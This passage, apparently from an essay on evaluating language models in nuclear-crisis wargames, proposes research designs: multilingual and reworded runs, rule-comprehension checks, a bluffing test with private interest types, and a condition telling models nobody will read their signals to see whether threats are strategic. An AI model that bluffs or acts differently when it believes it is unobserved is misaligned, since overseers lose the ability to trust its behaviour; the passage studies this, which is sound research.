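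Researchers could test the explanation based on training texts by running the game in several languages. All of Payne's games were in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out, and Japanese texts may describe nuclear weapons very differently. Each version would need several wordings, because *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, can change a model's decisions.

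Researchers should also check that the players understand the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of simulated races to develop AI, tests whether an agent can recall the rules, reconstruct the current position and predict the result of a move before drawing conclusions about its strategy. In Payne's game, researchers could similarly ask models to rank the 30 actions by severity. A model that failed this test might send misleading signals by mistake.

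A test for bluffing would have to give each player a private type. For example, half the players could learn that the territory is vital to them, and the other half that it is worth little. Their opponents would know only that both types exist, and would see each signal before choosing how to respond. The test would include no accidents, and each player would write down its plan before sending a signal.

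Suppose that 80 of 100 players with a vital interest threaten war, and so do 60 of 100 with a minor one. Of those 60, 50 are bluffing, because they had already planned to back down if the opponent stood firm. An opponent who hears the threat should raise its estimate of the probability that the interest is vital from 50% to only 57%, since 80 of the 140 threats come from players with a vital interest.

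Researchers could tell some players that nobody will read their signals. If players with a minor interest at stake threaten war 60% of the time when told the opponent will read their signals and 10% of the time when told nobody will, most of their threats in the first case are attempts to influence the opponent. If the rate hardly changes, the models may be imitating how a leader would talk in a crisis.

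Finally, people should play the same games as the models, ideally including some with experience of government. Researchers can also use the historical record. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares simulated moves with how states behaved in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. But models are trained on accounts of those disputes and may repeat what happened. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They therefore suggest changing the facts of a historical case step by step to see when a model stops repeating history. Even then, the highest steps of the escalation ladder can't be checked against history, because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war.
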